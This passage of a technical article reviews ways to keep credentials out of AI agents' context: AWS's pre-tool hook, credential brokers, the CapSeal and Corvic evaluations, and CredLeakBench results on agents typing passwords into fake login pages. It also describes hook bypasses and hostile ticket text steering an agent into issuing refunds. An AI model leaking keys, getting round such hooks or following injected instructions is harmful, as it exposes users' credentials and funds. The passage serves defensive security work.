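AWS also provides written guidance for the agent and a hook that runs before each tool call. The hook blocks attempts to fetch a secret directly, for example with `get-secret-value`, and directs the agent to use a reference instead.

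Unlike a broker, the wrapper gives the real password to the program it starts. If that program prints its settings in an error message, the password enters the context. OpenHands and Letta search the output for such values, but AWS doesn't describe a similar step. One example in AWS's instructions for agents writes the password to a configuration file, which the agent could then open. The wrapper also doesn't limit which hosts can receive the password, so the agent's command determines where it is sent.

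The agent's environment also needs permission to read the secrets, since the wrapper runs there. That permission may let the agent fetch a secret in a way that the hook doesn't recognise. AWS's documentation calls the feature "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary", which is more accurate than the announcement's promise that "plaintext secrets never appear in model context" (AWS, 2026). Reference substitution has the advantage of working with almost any program, including the database programs that Docker's proxy can't serve.

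### Why a credential should be tied to a host

An agent can send a password to the wrong place while doing exactly what the user asked. CredLeakBench, Ahmed and colleagues' test of seven models on fake login pages, measures how often this happens. It pairs each fake page with a genuine one for the same service and request, so an agent that refused every login would also do badly. When the user supplied the link, leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for a small Llama model.

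Those rates are averages over four conditions, and the table shows three of them. In one, the model had no guidance. In another, it received the official domain and an instruction to compare it with the page's domain. In the third, it had a tool that made the comparison.

| Model | No guidance | Instruction to compare | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
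| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% |

Three of these figures are exactly 12.5%, or one in eight, probably because the model was deceived by every fake page that used plain HTTP and by no others. The fake pages used eight kinds of deception in equal numbers, such as a misspelled domain or a bare IP address. The plain HTTP pages had the correct domain, but anyone who could observe the connection could read the password. Across all four conditions, the seven models leaked in 81% to 94% of the plain HTTP cases. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models tend to compare the domain and ignore whether the connection is encrypted.

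A broker can check both in code every time. If an agent behind Docker's proxy submits its key to a fake page, the page receives only the dummy value. A broker that looks up the address by the service's name also ignores a misleading link in an email, which could help with another weakness in the study. In some tests, a fake email concerned a real bill, and the agent could find the genuine address elsewhere. The best model, GPT-5-mini, logged in at the real site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of these cases.

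CredLeakBench's agents typed passwords into web forms, and the benchmark did not test a broker. Docker's proxy wouldn't fill in such a form because it replaces values only in headers. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design based on passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on a person's device. As with passkeys, trusted software would control which site receives the login, so a deceived agent couldn't send it to the wrong one.

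### The Corvic evaluation

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker sold by their employer, Corvic. The agent's code receives only the names of connectors, which are stored records that each contain a service's address and key. The researchers ran two experiments, each with one connector, and made 16 security checks in total. They wrote down the expected result of each check beforehand.

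In one experiment, code in the sandbox sent GitHub a request without a key, and GitHub treated it as coming from a logged-in user, so the broker must have added the key. The researchers also sent requests to public services that return whatever they receive, and none of them had received the key. A request to OpenAI failed because it contained no credentials. A search of the environment variables found no credentials either. All 16 checks in the two experiments had the expected outcome.

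The other experiment used FRED, an economic data service. Its connector failed to authenticate because the broker was set to put the key in a header, while FRED takes it in the URL's query string. The key didn't leak, but the agent couldn't get its data. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 security checks. The failure also makes the experiment's other results less informative, because the absence of the key elsewhere proves little when the broker hasn't been shown to deliver it to the right host. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, but only the FRED experiment included a search of common file locations, which found no credentials.

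The researchers tested their employer's product in their own account and chose the checks themselves, so the result shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is. They searched for credentials by format and name, which could miss an unfamiliar kind of key. They also did not test redirects, in which a permitted host sends a request on to another host. A broker that follows a redirect with the key attached would give the key to the second host.

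### CapSeal

A host rule doesn't limit what an agent does at the permitted host. If Northmill's payment key allows refunds, an agent that only needs to look up payments can also issue refunds. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that also limits which actions the agent can take.

The agent first asks for permission to perform one kind of action. If its policy allows the action, the broker returns a handle, a reference that works only in that session. At Northmill, a handle might allow the agent to read payment records up to 20 times in the next ten minutes. A refund request made with that handle would fail, even though the key permits refunds. Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request's method, host, path and size, and can also check the structure of its body. The broker rejects any login header the agent supplied, adds the real key and removes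 credentials from the response.

The handle stops working when it expires, reaches its limit or is revoked. Each call carries a sequence number and a one-time value, so nobody can record a call and send it again. For SSH, the broker runs the command itself and accepts only commands that fit an approved template.

Jin and colleagues tested a prototype of CapSeal with scripted requests to local servers. When prompts asked for an API key, two comparison systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. This result mostly follows from the design, since CapSeal's agent had no key to reveal. In the SSH version of the test, none of the three systems leaked anything.

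The tests of unauthorised use were meant to measure the benefit of narrower permissions. They provide no evidence that CapSeal's restrictions helped, because no system allowed a forbidden action, including the two without those restrictions. CapSeal was fast, adding about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

### What still reaches the context

A broker protects only the credentials stored in it. A user may paste a key into the chat, and the project's files may contain others. Docker's *Security model* explains that the sandbox normally shares the project folder with the agent, so the agent could still print Northmill's `.env` file. Northmill would have to move the payment key to the broker and delete it from the file.

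Responses can also contain secrets. An error message may repeat the request's headers, including the key that the broker added. When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret, it searches the response for that value in its original form and three encoded forms. It blocks partial responses, probably because one could contain only part of a secret. Docker warns that a service could still alter the secret in a way the proxy misses. The proxy also doesn't look for secrets it didn't insert, such as a new access token that the agent asked a service to create.

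The executor should therefore still redact tool results. A broker makes exact-value matching easier, since it already holds the values to search for. A key that the broker manages should never appear in the context, so a match indicates a fault and the executor should alert a developer.

The broker's logs need redaction too, since it handles real keys and may record the requests it sends. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login headers, cookies, secrets in query strings and signed URLs. They would keep the connector's name and the broker's decision so that a developer can still trace what happened.

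The broker does little to keep internal addresses out of the context. If the agent refers to a service by name, its requests don't need to contain the host name. But the host name can still enter the context through configuration files, links in responses and errors such as "connection to payments.int.northmill.example refused". Northmill therefore still has to redact these addresses from replies to outsiders.

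### Misuse of a key the agent never sees

An agent can misuse a credential through the broker without knowing its value. *Kairos* (2026) notes that isolating an agent limits where its actions have effects but not what it does with the access it has. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on an attacker's behalf. If hostile text in a customer's ticket steers Northmill's agent into issuing a refund, the broker adds the key as usual. A redactor finds nothing to remove, since the key never appears in the text.

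Host rules don't prevent this misuse either. Docker's built-in GitHub setting covers `gist.github.com`, where users publish snippets of text, so an agent with a broad enough token could publish private code there.

Kenney and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings to score each threat. They estimated that the broker lowered the score for connectors with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. They estimated a larger drop for pasted secrets, from 25 to 4, but this seems to assume that users will store keys in the broker instead of pasting them.

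The remedy is to give each credential as few permissions as possible. Northmill could create one payment key that can only read records and another that can issue refunds, and give the support agent only the first. Kenney and colleagues also recommend that a person approve transfers, deletions and publication, and that ordinary code outside the model check every request.

### Revoking and replacing a leaked key

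Redacting a leaked key doesn't remove the copies that already exist. The owner has to revoke the key, so that the service no longer accepts it, and issue a new one. Truffle Security found more than half a million working credentials in public code, which suggests that many owners never do this.

Deleting the key from the file isn't enough. In Maiti's audit, the automated fix removed the keys from the start-up files but saved backups that could still contain them. Maiti also recommends moving to a broker, but only as a later migration step, so the audit doesn't show how well one works.

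A broker makes a key easier to replace because the key is in one place. In Docker's sandboxes, a new value takes effect without a restart. The proxy can also fetch keys from another store, such as a password manager, but by default it reuses each one for 55 minutes. If Northmill replaces a key there and revokes the old one, requests may fail until the proxy fetches the new value. Northmill can avoid this by having the proxy fetch the key for every request.

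The drawback of keeping all the keys in one place is that a single break-in can expose them all. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to the secrets that users had stored for their applications and advised affected users to replace theirs.

Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from leaks that nobody notices. Claude Code keeps its transcripts for 30 days by default, so a thief could use a permanent key from a transcript at any time that month. A one-hour token would be useless for almost all of that time. But an hour is long enough for a fast attacker. In the Microsoft case, the attacker's agent needed only five minutes. Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do in that time.
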